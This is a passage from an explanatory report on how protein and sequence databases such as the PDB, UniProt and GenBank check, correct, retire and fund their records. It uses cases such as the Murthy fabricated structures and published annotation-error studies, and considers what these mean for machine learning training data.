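At the recent rate, reviewers would need around 100,000 years to cover UniProt's January 2026 backlog. *Multi-Modal CLIP-Informed Protein Editing* reports 570,420 reviewed entries in January 2024, and UniProt (2026) gives 576,073 for November 2026, an increase of about 2,000 a year. This net growth understates the work, since UniProt also revises old entries. Its November release added 332 sequences and changed the annotations of 506,048 entries.

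Even reviewed entries can contain claims that no one has confirmed by experiment. UniProt has direct evidence of the protein's existence for 21.2% of them, and infers it from similar proteins for 66.9%. The reviewed tier also favours widely studied organisms, and 20 species account for more than a fifth of its entries.

UniProt deals with this partly by labelling each statement in a record with its source, which may be a publication, a rule for transferring annotations between similar proteins, or an algorithm (*Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*). A user can therefore accept a record's experimental statements and ignore its predicted ones.

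Pruning the unreviewed tier is also meant to widen its coverage. UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) sets out a plan to keep at least one representative set of proteins for every sequenced species. The plan would cover 34% more species with up to 43% fewer proteins. UniProt would keep all reviewed entries, as well as unreviewed ones with experimental evidence of function or a known structure. It expects to annotate the smaller collection better. The plan disadvantages people whose organism or strain is not a representative, although they can ask UniProt to make it one.

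### Keeping predictions apart from measurements

The PDB archives experimentally determined structures, and purely computed models are kept in other databases. The largest is the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, which Google DeepMind runs with the European Bioinformatics Institute. It offers over 200 million predictions, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*, or more than 700 for every structure in the PDB.

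Users often want both measured and computed structures, so RCSB PDB's website shows more than a million computed models next to the measured ones. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* (2024) describes how users can tell them apart. A measured structure has a dark blue flask beside it, and a computed one has a light blue computer screen. Searches leave out computed models unless the user switches them on. Each model's page has a warning that no experimental data exist to verify it, and colours show the prediction program's confidence score for each region. Users are generally advised to ignore regions that score below 70 out of 100.

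These confidence scores are useful, but they come from the program that made the prediction, while the free R-factor in a validation report comes from measurements that the model-builder did not fit. A computed model can have perfect geometry and no clashes and still have the wrong shape. Prediction programs also have known weaknesses with ligands, large complexes and proteins that take more than one form.

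A structure in the PDB must be based on measurements, but researchers may also use predictions to produce it. Over 90% of new X-ray structures start from an earlier structure or a computed model, which researchers then fit to their own measurements. Since late 2024 the PDB has also included "integrative" structures, which combine data from several kinds of experiment and sometimes include predicted parts.

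Keeping predicted structures separate from experimental ones protects the PDB's value as evidence. If the predictions had been added unlabelled, they would have far outnumbered the experimental structures. Percentiles would mostly rank new structures against a program's output, and anyone testing that program against the archive would largely be comparing it with its own output. A user who found the same shape in 50 entries could not tell whether 50 laboratories had observed it or one model had predicted it 50 times. Labels alone could prevent much of this, but only if everyone who copied the data also copied the labels.

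### What gets past the checks

Nearly all of these checks compare one part of a deposit with another, or with structures already in the archive. They are good at finding inconsistencies but much weaker at detecting fabrication, since someone who invents a model can calculate measurements to match it. Gore and colleagues argue that raw data would allow a fuller independent check, but the wwPDB requires only processed measurements and encourages depositors to put the raw data in other archives.

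The checks can also miss a wrong interpretation of genuine data. A crystal contains many copies of a protein packed together, and it may be unclear which of them form a working unit in the cell. Software proposes likely groupings and a biocurator picks among them, but Young and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally impossible to know which grouping is real without further experiments.

The archive sometimes publishes a structure even though the checks found a problem. For example, entry 1ZK4 is an enzyme with a helper molecule called NADP bound to it, and the NADP fits the measurements very poorly. The validation report includes the score that shows this, but developers who download thousands of coordinate files for training will miss it unless they also collect the reports, which the wwPDB provides in machine-readable form.

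More thorough checking also requires more work from depositors. After OneDep launched in 2014, the number of mandatory items in the dictionary rose from 1,249 to 2,280. These cover every experimental method, and the software can read some of them from the uploaded files, but the burden still grew. The extra work does not seem to have deterred crystallographers, since deposits rose to 17,063 in 2023, though the journals' rules left them little choice.

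A long form is more likely to deter deposits when a repository has no such gate. In the earlier example, if depositing took six days instead of three, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of being stopped were above 10%, instead of 5%. The wwPDB has been trying to reduce the work without dropping the requirements. Its *2026 News* (2026) announced in July that depositors could reuse metadata from their previous entries, and in August that new tools would let them deposit directly from the software they use to solve structures.

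## What happens when a record turns out to be wrong?

Some errors get past a repository's checks, and by the time anyone notices, other people may have cited or copied the record. The repository then has to correct the record without breaking those citations or hiding what earlier users downloaded.

### Correcting an entry without erasing it

Until 2017, depositors who improved the atomic coordinates of a released PDB structure received a new accession number, and the archive retired the old entry. RCSB PDB (2017) acknowledged that this broke the connection between a structure and the papers that used it, which discouraged depositors from submitting corrections. In October 2017 the wwPDB introduced version numbers, so a corrected structure could keep its accession number.

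*PDB Entry Versioning* (2019), from the archive's Japanese partner PDBj, explains the rules. A change to the coordinates, the sequence or the chemistry creates a new major version, as with the corrected ion in 6VYO. Any other change, such as adding a citation, creates a minor version. The archive keeps every major version, but only the latest minor version within each. According to PDBj's *Improve your previously released coordinates AND keep your original PDB ID*, depositors could at first submit new coordinates only for structures deposited through OneDep, and biocurators process the revised model before releasing it.

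If the measurements change, the depositor has to make a new deposit with a new number. The archive can then mark the old entry "obsolete", which removes it from the main collection and points users to its replacement. This can happen long after release. RCSB PDB's *Structure of mammalian C3 with an intact thioester at 3A resolution* shows that entry 2B39, released in 2006, was replaced by 8CEM in 2023.

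Obsolete entries remain available for download. wwPDB policy is that "under no circumstances can a released structure be withdrawn", meaning removed altogether. An entry made obsolete without a replacement must include the reason. The archive did not always record these reasons, according to a wwPDB message to crystallographers, *A few words on obsoleted entries and validation reports*.

When the wwPDB tidies up names and metadata across the whole archive, which it calls remediation, it publishes a description of the changes and keeps a snapshot of the older files. It doesn't contact individual depositors. The news listed with wwPDB's *Time-stamped Copies of PDB and EMDB Archives* (2026) includes an August announcement about the remediation of entries that contain metals. Developers who train a machine learning model on a dated copy of the archive can state exactly which data they used.

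### Who may change a record

Repositories differ in how much control they leave to the people who supplied the data.

| Collection | Who controls an entry | What staff can do on their own |
|---|---|---|
| PDB | The depositing group's lead scientist | Standardise names and metadata, or initiate an update |
| GenBank | The submitter | Flag a problem, but not change the sequence |
| RefSeq | Curators, for most entries | Correct, replace or remove an entry |
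| UniProt | UniProt's staff | Revise annotations, or remove an entry from the knowledgebase |

If the scientists named on a PDB entry disagree about a change, their lead scientist decides. Outsiders who interpret the same measurements differently can't edit the entry. They can deposit their own model as a separate entry, but the wwPDB releases it only after a peer-reviewed paper describes it.

The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs both GenBank and RefSeq, which it describes as a set of reference sequences derived from GenBank and its partners. According to a University of Vermont guide, GenBank records belong to their submitters and nobody else can alter them, but NCBI owns RefSeq records and can update them as knowledge improves. Some RefSeq genomes, however, are annotated by outside groups. When someone reports an error in one of these, NCBI's staff pass the report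 to the group and wait for an update, according to NCBI's *About RefSeq*.

### Twelve fabricated structures

In 2006 *Nature* published three structures of C3b, an immune system protein. One came from Piet Gros's laboratory at Utrecht University, one from the company Genentech, and the third, PDB entry 2HR0, from H.M. Krishna Murthy's group at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Grant reports in *Crystallographer faked data* that a graduate student alerted Gros to possible problems with Murthy's work.

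Gros's group found large gaps between layers of molecules in 2HR0. A crystal holds together because neighbouring molecules touch, so these layers could not have formed a crystal. Protein crystals also contain water or another solvent, which always affects the X-ray measurements, but the measurements deposited with 2HR0 showed no sign of solvent, as one would expect if someone had calculated them from a model of the protein alone. Murthy could not explain the gaps to Gros's satisfaction, so Gros and his colleagues looked at more of Murthy's structures and wrote to *Nature* and the university.

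Murthy deposited X-ray measurements with 2HR0 before the PDB required them. If he had supplied only coordinates, outsiders could still have seen the gaps, but not the missing solvent. Testing the model against the measurements would not have been enough to reveal the problem. *Amended Recommended Decision* (2018), from the US health department's Departmental Appeals Board, explains that in several entries the measurements matched the model even where it put two atoms in the same place, a match that a real experiment could not have produced.

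In December 2009 the university announced that it wanted 12 PDB entries removed and 10 papers retracted. Its investigation, helped by a panel of independent protein scientists, had concluded that the structures violated basic physical and chemical laws. Murthy had not supplied enough data for the panel to determine where the errors came from. He denied misconduct.

In April 2018, the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in research funded by the health department, issued its final finding that Murthy had falsified or fabricated 11 structures, which appeared in nine papers and 12 PDB entries. It found that he had also faked the measurements for six of them. The US government barred him from its contracts and grants for ten years. Murthy had argued that his errors were honest and common, but the judge who reviewed the case concluded that he had either invented the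 structures or not cared whether they were true.

The judge's decision also shows how a dishonest depositor can misuse the right to make corrections. The PDB had flagged problems in several of Murthy's deposits, including overlapping atoms, and invited him to fix them, but he didn't. When people asked about the gaps in entry 1G40, he replaced its coordinates with new ones that removed the gaps but contained impossible overlaps. He replaced another suspect entry with an almost identical model in which he had shifted some atoms.

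The PDB removed one of the 12 entries in December 2009, three in February 2010 and one, 2HR0, in January 2016, each because a journal had retracted the paper. It removed the other seven on 9 May 2018. RCSB PDB's *Crystal structure of a complement protein that regulates both pathways of complement* shows that one of these, 1G40, had been public since February 2001. Users could therefore download a fabricated structure as a current entry for 17 years, including more than eight after the university asked for its removal.

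Most of the delay after 2009 came from the rules. The archive does not make an entry obsolete at an employer's request unless there is also a retraction or a formal report from a government agency. wwPDB removed the last seven entries within four weeks of receiving the Office of Research Integrity's request. It had earlier cited due process for the depositor as one reason for the policy. This is a serious reason, since an employer may have a grudge, and Murthy did claim to be the victim of a vendetta.

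A repository can warn users before it decides whether to remove an entry. The journal *PNAS* published expressions of concern about two of Murthy's papers in April 2010, eight years before the matching entries became obsolete. The wwPDB already attaches a caveat to an entry when its paper is published before the depositor has resolved problems with the entry. If it did the same for entries whose accuracy an institution has publicly disputed, users would get a warning and the depositor could still contest the case.

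Fabrication seems to be rare in the PDB, though this was not the only case. Proteopedia's *Retractions and Fraud* describes how Robert Schwarzenbacher of the University of Salzburg confessed to fabricating data and lost his job. A journal retracted the crystallographic results in 2013, three years after publishing them.

The removed entries still exist. PDBj's *Obsolete* page for 2HR0 gives the retraction, the date and the reason, and offers the files for download. This helps anyone who wants to study the fraud or find work that relied on it. But anyone who copied the main archive before May 2018 may still have fabricated structures without the retraction notice, just as copies of withdrawn AI datasets still circulate.

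### How much of the sequence data is wrong?

Honest mistakes are much more common than fraud, especially in sequence databases. In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked whether enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, were listed with the right function. They tested 7,255 database sequences listed with the functions of 37 enzyme families already studied closely in experiments. To pass, a sequence had to match the known patterns of its family and contain the parts needed for the reaction.

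Swiss-Prot, UniProt's expert-reviewed tier, had error rates close to zero for most families. Error rates were much higher in the other three collections, TrEMBL (UniProt's unreviewed tier), NR (GenBank's protein collection) and KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways). Their average error rates for groups of related families ranged from about 5% to 63%. In one large group, the enolases, 24% of the labels in NR were wrong, as were 22% in both TrEMBL and KEGG.

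In NR, 85% of the errors were labels more specific than the evidence justified. Related enzymes often share part of their chemistry but carry out different reactions, so software that copies the label of a similar sequence can easily name the wrong reaction. Schnoes and colleagues also found that almost none of the relevant sequences submitted to NR in 1993 had a wrong label, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005.

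When Schnoes and colleagues later looked up 111 of the misannotated sequences in NR, 107 still had the same wrong label and only three had a corrected one. The results can't be generalised to all proteins, because the chosen families are harder than most to tell apart. They seem reliable for those families, since later experiments on 27 of the proteins agreed with the method's results in 26 cases.

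A more recent test used a laboratory instead of a computer. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes testing 122 sequences from a single class of enzymes, many of which did not carry out the expected reaction. These results and the sequences' similarities suggest that at least 78% of the class may be mislabeled. The figure covers only one understudied class, so it can't be compared directly with the 2009 averages.

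A sequence can also come from the wrong organism. Human DNA gets into samples from the people handling them, and bacteria live in or on most animals. *Terminating contamination* (Steinegger and Salzberg, 2020) searched for nearly identical stretches of DNA in organisms from different kingdoms, such as animals and bacteria, which should almost never share them. It found 2,161,746 contaminated sequences in GenBank and 114,035 in RefSeq, or 0.54% and 0.34% of the entries. Even the reference genomes of humans and of the worm *C. elegans* contained some bacterial DNA.

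Contamination can also create records of proteins that don't exist. Steinegger and Salzberg found 185 nearly identical "bacterial" proteins in very different bacteria. The DNA coding for them matched the sheep genome, so software had apparently translated stray sheep DNA into protein sequences and listed them under bacteria.

NCBI's staff have since run a more sensitive search on a larger GenBank and found 23.4 million suspect sequences, containing 0.16% of the DNA in its genomes (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2024, *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX*). Half of the suspect DNA was in only 161 genomes. Maize DNA had entered several samples through cornstarch used to absorb moisture during shipping.

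### How errors spread

Suppose a database has 1,000 source entries, 20 of which have the wrong label, and software has copied each entry's label to 100 similar sequences. Of the 100,000 copied labels, 2,000 are wrong. If curators correct the 20 source entries, the 2,000 wrong copies remain.

Suppose errors in 20 records have been copied into 2,000 other entries. If each copy includes the accession number and version of its source, a program can find all 2,000 by searching for the 20 accession numbers. If only 60% include this information, the program will miss 800. Those 800 can bring the error back, because each repaired source disagrees with up to 100 similar entries, and software that labels new sequences with the most common name among their relatives will choose the wrong name.

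Schnoes and colleagues describe this problem in NR, where databases often reused labels without recording their source. In one case, a bacterial protein and 11 close relatives had the same wrong label, probably because of copying. In another, researchers had shown in the laboratory that a soybean protein was not the enzyme its label named, but both NR and Swiss-Prot kept the wrong label.

Errors in records can cause mistakes in the software that looks for them. Steinegger and Salzberg's program flagged 22,013 sequences in a 2009 mouse genome as contaminated. Astashyn and colleagues found that the program had matched them to contaminated entries, such as a plant sequence containing mouse DNA.

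Repairing the database doesn't correct a model already trained on the 2,000 wrong copies. The developers have to retrain the model, or fine-tune it on corrected examples and test whether the wrong answers are gone. To do either properly, they need to know which examples were wrong, so they should keep a list of the accession numbers and versions they used.

Copied errors are also likely to do more damage than the same number of scattered ones. Two thousand random mistakes among 100,000 examples might have little effect, because similar examples with the right label would usually outweigh them. But here the mistakes form 20 groups of 100, and almost every example within each group has the wrong label. Removing near-duplicates before training would reduce the repetition, but it could also discard the repaired source and keep a wrong copy. If the held-out test set contains copies of the same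 errors, the test will count wrong answers that match them as correct.

### Depositors or curators?

The main argument for letting depositors control their records is that they know the experiment. They have the laboratory notes and often the raw data, and their names are on the entry, so an honest depositor has good reason to fix a mistake, as Joachimiak did with 6VYO. Depositors can also stop a curator from "correcting" something unusual but real. Some insects and worms, for instance, have bacterial genes that are truly part of their genomes. Astashyn and colleagues found 1,176 possible cases in 366 invertebrate genomes, and their program marks these separately instead of treating them as ordinary contamination.

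Depositors may also retire, lose interest or, like Murthy, have something to hide. Some records become wrong only when knowledge changes, long after people have stopped maintaining them. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* gives the example of lysozyme, an enzyme whose accepted mechanism stood for over 50 years until new work challenged it in 2001.

Curators can act without waiting for thousands of depositors and can apply one standard to every entry. For example, NCBI staff removed 79,593 contaminated sequences from 124 RefSeq genomes of animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and dropped 1,284 genomes of bacteria and archaea. By 2023, the amount of contaminated DNA in RefSeq had fallen from its 2020 peak by 90% for eukaryotes and 53% for bacteria and archaea. In GenBank, where changes need the submitter's permission, the contaminated share stayed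 about the same from 2017 to 2023. Staff got 100 GenBank genomes cleaned, and they labelled 409 others "contaminated".

Curator control does not explain the whole difference between RefSeq and GenBank, because RefSeq has stricter entry requirements and NCBI chose to clean it first. But the fall after 2020 is hard to explain without curator control. RefSeq also avoids much of the conflict over ownership, because its curators work on a derived collection and leave the submitter's original in GenBank.

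User reports could make up for some of the weaknesses of depositor control, since outsiders often find errors that depositors and curators have missed. When Steinegger and Salzberg told the group behind the turkey genome that it contained 6,698 contaminated fragments, the group removed them all and released a new version. Gros also reported a real problem to the person responsible, but the entry stayed up for years. These two cases don't show how often reports lead to corrections, but they suggest that reporting works well when the person who controls the record is willing to act, and that users need another route when that person is not.

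A repository could publish each credible report beside the entry and give the depositor a fixed time to answer. If no answer came, curators could add a warning, or correct the entry in a derived collection, without changing the original. This would take expert staff. The bioinformatician Gert Vriend, who helped analyse Murthy's structures, told Grant that it took an expert to see from the numbers that something was wrong with C3b. A repository that published every complaint unchecked would also give careless or hostile critics an easy way to discredit good data.

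## Who pays for and runs the archives, and what happens when support ends?

Repositories need money every year to pay the biocurators who check and correct records and the programmers who maintain the software. The PDB has stayed funded for 55 years, even through a complete change of host. Many other repositories have closed, and some of their data was lost.

### One archive, several hosts

For more than two decades, the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory ran the only centre that accepted and processed PDB deposits. In 1998 a new group, the Research Collaboratory for Structural Bioinformatics (RCSB), won the competition for the federal funding. Rutgers University, the San Diego Supercomputer Center and a federal standards institute had formed the group. Centres in Britain and Japan joined the work at about the same time.

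In 2003 the three centres signed the agreement that created the wwPDB. Under the agreement, every centre distributes an identical copy of the archive, arranged in the same folders (wwPDB, 2003). Only one member, the "archive keeper", may add or change files. RCSB took this role, which also includes coordinating the supply of accession numbers. With a single keeper, two centres can't publish conflicting versions of an entry. All members must agree before the keeper changes the data dictionary.

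The partnership now has five full members and an associate member in China. Depositors use the centre for their region, so a Brazilian laboratory sends its structures to the American centre and a Kenyan one sends them to the European centre. Electron microscopy maps and NMR measurements have separate archives, each with its own keeper. The members' leaders meet an advisory committee once a year. The 2003 agreement let each member appoint two people to the committee and invited two international scientific bodies to appoint one each, so that members could take disputes to a body outside their own organizations.

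The mirrors protect released data better than they protect the service that checks new data. If one centre closed, the others would still have every released file, and they could take over its work because they use the same format and deposition software. But in 2023 the American centre processed about 40% of new deposits, and without it the others would have had to process 65% more. They would also need a new keeper for the archive. The 2003 agreement does not name one in advance, but requires the members to reach a new agreement if one of them can no longer do its job.

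The members also have different funders, so they are unlikely to all lose funding at once. Berman and Burley list three federal agencies for the American centre, while the European one relies on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), the Wellcome Trust, British research councils and the European Union. Most of this money comes in grants that last a few years. Slides from wwPDB (2021) show Japanese funding for 2019–2022 and European funding for 2021–2025. They also describe the NMR archive's budget as "inadequate" after the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned down one of the archive's funding applications.

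### What the PDB costs to run

Berman and Burley, who have both led the American centre, calculated what it spent in 2023 on each part of its work.

| Task | Budget | Work done | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and curating new deposits | $2.8 million | 6,698 deposits | $420 per deposit |
| Preserving the whole archive | $2.2 million | 214,070 structures | $10 per structure per year |
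| Distributing data through its website | $2.5 million | 8.2 million internet addresses served | 30 cents per address |

The three budgets add up to $7.5 million. The archive pays to curate each structure once but pays to preserve it every year, so after about 41 years it will have spent as much on preserving an average structure as on curating it. Storage can account for little of the preservation cost, since the whole archive takes up about 1.4 terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Preservation would cost nearly as much as it does now if deposits stopped.

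Berman and Burley estimate that replacing the archive's structures would cost about $21 billion, or roughly $98,000 per structure. They have an obvious interest in a high figure, but their main point doesn't depend on it. If a structure really cost a tenth as much to determine, accepting it into the archive would still add only about 4% to that cost.

Replacement cost is also different from value. Nobody would pay to determine some of the structures in the PDB again, while one that leads to a new drug may be worth far more than it cost. Some data can't be replaced at any price. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* (Dowding, Dunne and colleagues, 2026) puts the replacement cost of three fossil databases at $3.6 billion, but notes that this assumes people can still reach the original sites, some of which may have been destroyed.

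A 2017 study by Rutgers University estimated the economic value of public-sector use of data from the PDB's American centre at $9.2 billion, more than 1,500 times the centre's federal funding that year. Rutgers hosts the centre, so this estimate is no more independent than the other one.

### Who pays, and how it has worked out

Repositories usually depend on research grants that they have to win again every few years. FlyBase, a database of fruit fly genetics, shows the risk of relying on a single grant for nearly all funding. According to PLOS, NIH gave it about $2 million a year, and some 4,000 laboratories use it. In May 2025 NIH terminated all its grants to Harvard University, including FlyBase's. The grant made up about 90% of FlyBase's funding and paid the salaries of about 16 people, as The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations* reports. FlyBase told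 its users that the teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge had also lost their money, because it reached them through Harvard.

FlyBase then asked for donations. The Harvard Crimson reports that the Indiana team raised about $75,000, less than 4% of the annual grant, and that the New Mexico team had to lay off its curator. In October, FlyBase (2025) thanked the Wellcome Trust, The Navigation Fund and several individuals for larger gifts that secured another year.

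By March 2026 NIH had restored the money for the American teams but not for the curators in Cambridge, according to FlyBase (2026). The Cambridge team now asks laboratories to give £200 ($250) a year for each person who works on flies. FlyBase warns that without these contributions the database "will become frozen in its current state". Replacing the original grant would take 8,000 researchers paying $250 each, or two in every laboratory that uses FlyBase. Cambridge needs only part of that sum, but laboratories can use the database without paying. Donations have kept FlyBase going for longer, but they have not yet been shown to replace a grant.

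An archive can charge its users through subscriptions. TAIR, a database on the small plant that geneticists use as a model, sells them to countries, universities, companies and individuals. Other users can view a limited number of pages free each month, according to *Funding knowledgebases*, a comparison of funding models. Subscriptions make TAIR less exposed to the loss of one grant than FlyBase was, but fewer people can use the data. A monthly page limit is particularly unsuitable for anyone who needs the whole collection, such as the developer of a machine learning model.

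Some repositories have their own line in a government budget. *AgBioData consortium recommendations for sustainable genomics and genetics databases for agriculture* compares the finances of crop and livestock databases and finds that those with long-term funding from the US Department of Agriculture had the most stable support. These databases mostly serve valuable crops with large industries, such as maize and soybeans, so repositories in other fields may struggle to get similar funding. A government can also withdraw its support, as scientists who worked for other US agencies found in 2025.

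An institution that many governments own is harder for one government to close. EMBL, which runs the PDB's European centre through its European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), is an intergovernmental body set up by treaty, according to wwPDB's *Charter of the Worldwide Protein Data Bank* (2021). Its member states pay for much of its work but not all of it, so EMBL-EBI, which manages more than 30 open data resources, also applies for grants.

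In October 2026 the European Commission announced €57 million for three resources that EMBL-EBI runs with partners, according to *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources* (Allueva y Álava, 2026). UniProt gets €30 million. GENCODE, which identifies the genes in the human and mouse genomes, gets €19 million, and Europe PMC, a library of biomedical papers, gets €8 million. The announcement does not state how many years the money has to last, so the grants can't be compared with annual costs. In *EU earmarks €30 million to reference protein knowledgebase UniProt*, the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, one of UniProt's partners, linked the award to Europe's competitiveness and "data sovereignty". Governments may be more willing to pay for a database when they fear depending on another country for it.

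In 2025, the Global Biodata Coalition's *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* reported that changes in American funding were already hurting more than half of the databases represented at a meeting of managers of leading biological databases. Restrictions on passing NIH money to partners abroad were a particular problem.

### How often repositories close

In *Disappearing repositories* (2023), Strecker, Pampel and colleagues used re3data, an international registry of research data repositories, to count how many had shut down. Of the 3,069 repositories listed in January 2023, 191 (6.2%) had closed, the first in 1999. Half of the closed repositories with known dates had lasted 12 years or less. This figure excludes repositories that are still open, so it doesn't measure how long a typical repository lasts.

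Strecker and colleagues could not find out why 120 of the 191 closed repositories had shut down. The most common reason among the rest was reorganisation or a completed mission (37 cases), followed by a loss of funding (27). Backups protect against technical problems, which explained only five closures, and hacking, which explained two, but not against the more common causes.

In 84 cases another repository had taken over the closed repository's data, and 23 closed repositories still offered limited access. For the other 90, or 47%, there was no sign that the data was still publicly available. Some of it may have moved without any notice on the old website, so 47% is probably too high as an estimate of actual loss. Moving the data isn't always a permanent solution. In three cases the new repository also closed, and in one of those there was no sign of where the data went next.

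Gibson and Thaney (2026) note in *Who Will Keep Research Data Infrastructure Open and Running?* that more than half of these closures have happened since 2018. This is weak evidence that repositories have become more fragile, because there were also more repositories by then, and Strecker and colleagues describe the growth in closures since 2012 as fairly steady. However, their count ended in January 2023, so it excludes any closures caused by the American cuts of 2025.

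Smaller databases run by groups of scientists seem to fare much worse. Dowding and colleagues examined 118 open databases in palaeontology and related sciences, excluding any that belonged to state museums or geological surveys. Nearly half became inactive within five years, which is also the length of many large research grants. The paper is inconsistent about longer periods. Its abstract says that about 85% lasted less than 15 years, but its results section says that fewer than 15% survived ten years and only 5% remained active for more than 15. People may still be able to read an inactive database, however, even if nobody updates it.

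One database in the survey, a catalogue of microscopic marine fossils, went offline after a cyberattack on the Berlin museum that hosted it. Its maintainers are recovering it partly from copies that other people had put on Zenodo, a general-purpose repository. Several other databases had taken data from the catalogue, and the origin of their records became harder to trace while it was offline.

Closing an archive can do harm well beyond research. The Demographic and Health Surveys hold decades of data on population, health and nutrition from more than 90 countries. The US Agency for International Development, which funded the programme, suspended access to its databases in early 2025. Gibson and Thaney report that researchers in Malawi lost data they used to plan HIV treatment for about a million people. Researchers in Nigeria had nowhere to store new data on why women die in childbirth,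 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo waited months for the full results of a survey. The data still existed, but other countries relied on a service that one government could suspend.

For *Sustainability during instability*, Imker (2025) interviewed the people behind nine long-lived biological databases that had received US federal money. They expected a shutdown to make data harder to get and to scatter expertise that would be difficult to rebuild. Staff were already spending their time looking for money instead of improving the data. Nine databases can't show how common these problems are, and all nine had been unusually successful at surviving. But the interviewees' worries are more telling because they had long experience of finding money.

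### What a succession plan can do

A repository can prepare for its own closure. CoreTrustSeal, an international organisation that certifies data repositories, asks applicants to consider succession planning, which it defines as "preparations for handover of digital objects and services to another repository". The PDB has this certification. Certification gives depositors some assurance that a repository has considered what would happen if it closed, but it does not fund a handover.

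Strecker and colleagues found one certified repository, BIIACS, among the 90 that left no trace of their data. A forerunner of CoreTrustSeal certified it in 2013, after BIIACS had declared that it would keep its data in perpetuity. It shut down in 2018 without naming a successor. Its permanent identifiers stopped working, because such identifiers work only while someone keeps their addresses up to date.

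The Socioeconomic Data and Applications Center (SEDAC) had a much better plan. Columbia University ran it for NASA, and it distributed about 300 datasets on subjects such as population and poverty. CoreTrustSeal had certified it, and in 2022 it had signed an agreement for Columbia's libraries to host its works. In *Things Fall Apart*, SEDAC's former manager reports that NASA ordered it to stop work in March 2025, that the data had disappeared from NASA's catalogue by early April, and that the contract officially ended on 30 April (de Sherbinin, 2026).

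The planned successor was unsuitable because the libraries' system limited the size of files. SEDAC would have had to split its collection, and SEDAC's staff wanted to keep everything together. They considered several other places before Harvard Dataverse, a general-purpose repository, agreed to take the data. A separate project there already had funding for people who could load and describe the files. The new collection opened on 18 September, with the largest and oldest datasets still to follow. Meanwhile, NASA staff had made their own copy, and NASA had put the data back online by June, although some links did not work.

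SEDAC saved its data partly through good planning and partly through luck. Columbia had kept the copyright, so the staff were free to publish the data elsewhere, and they had a complete offline copy on discs. But de Sherbinin's team had to arrange the rescue while 12 of its members were losing their jobs, and they lost access to some internal files when the software licences on the servers expired. A trial transfer to the libraries would probably have revealed the problem with large files years earlier, and a reserve of a few months' salaries would have let the archivists finish the work without job-hunting at the same time.

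Even a successful transfer loses the expertise of the archive's staff. SEDAC's specialists knew each dataset's strengths and weaknesses and which uses it was fit for. A general-purpose repository can keep the files, but it does not employ people with that knowledge.

### Why upkeep is harder to fund than a new project

In *Why securing the sustainability of biodata resources has never been more important*, Guy Cochrane, scientific head of the Global Biodata Coalition, which works on the funding of biological databases, explains that scientists usually built these databases for their own communities. The rest of the world came to depend on them, but funders never cooperated enough internationally to share the cost. As a result, many heavily used databases rely on short-term grants from a few funders.

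Cooperation is difficult because each funder gains most when the others pay. Suppose an archive costs $10 million a year and supports the research of ten funders, each of which gains $5 million a year from it. The total benefit is $50 million, but no funder gains enough to justify paying the whole bill. If they split it equally, each would come out $4 million ahead, but a funder that left the bill to the other nine would come out $5 million ahead. A funder that starts a new project has less of this problem because it can claim the results as its own.

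Research grants also tend to reward new ideas, and an archive that works well changes little from year to year. Funders can easily see what a cut would save, but they may notice an archive's value only when it stops working. *The Alliance of Genome Resources* reports that in 2016 the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the main funder of databases on model organisms such as flies and worms, announced that it would reduce its support for them by 30% over about five years. The institute urged the databases to reorganise and save money together. When FlyBase lost its grant, it was already planning to join the shared system that followed, but the move was likely to take another two to three years, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year but future remains in flux*.

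There are good reasons not to fund every database forever, since some have done their job and some duplicate others. Dowding and colleagues describe a time-limited US National Science Foundation programme that gives a new geoscience database three years to build up, up to ten years of main support, and three years to wind down. During the main period, its managers must compete for renewal every three or four years. The final stage gives them paid time to find a successor, which SEDAC did not have. But the funding lasts at most 16 years, and the PDB was nearly 50 years old when its data made their best-known contribution to AI.

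### Could AI companies pay?

Companies that train models on archive data are an obvious source of funding. They benefit from the archives' work, and Cochrane notes that AI increases the demands on databases that are already short of resources. The sums would be small for a large company. For example, the American PDB centre received about $10 million in federal funding for its core operations in 2024.

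The PDB can't simply charge these companies, however, because it releases its data under CC0, a public-domain dedication that lets anyone use them for any purpose for free. About 500 other databases redistribute PDB data, and many drug companies keep their own copies. If the wwPDB charged for new entries, it would have to restrict everyone's access to identify who should pay, and it would break its promise to the scientists who deposited structures on the understanding that they would be free. It could charge for extra services such as guaranteed fast downloads, but a company that found these too expensive could get the same files from a mirror.

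Companies would therefore have to pay voluntarily, or governments would have to require payment by law. A voluntary scheme would face the same problem that the ten funders do, because every company benefits from the archive whether or not it contributes. A compulsory scheme would need rules on which companies must pay and for which uses. Governments have already faced this issue when trying to collect payments for the use of genetic data.

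A company that paid most of an archive's costs would have a lot of influence over it. The company might ask curators to spend their time on proteins that matter to its products, and the archive would find it hard to refuse. It could also stop paying when its plans changed, leaving the archive in the same position as FlyBase in May 2025. Public funders might make this more likely if they withdrew their own money because the company was paying.

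A one-off gift to an endowment would avoid much of this. If an endowment can safely spend 4% of its value each year, $250 million would cover the American centre's $10 million a year, at least until costs outgrew the investments. Donors could no longer threaten to withhold annual payments. Harvard Dataverse has its own endowment, which was one reason SEDAC's staff trusted it with their data.

Companies could also give data. Berman and Burley estimate that drug companies hold 100,000 or more unpublished structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them, and argue that many no longer have commercial value. Releasing them would help people who develop AI models for drug design, but curating 100,000 of them at $420 each would cost the PDB $42 million, so a company that donated structures would need to give money too.

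None of these arrangements would help a database much if AI companies don't use it. AI companies have a commercial reason to support the PDB, but probably much less reason to pay for a catalogue of marine microfossils. Small specialist databases like that one are the most likely to run out of money.

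## How did the archives make later machine learning successes possible?

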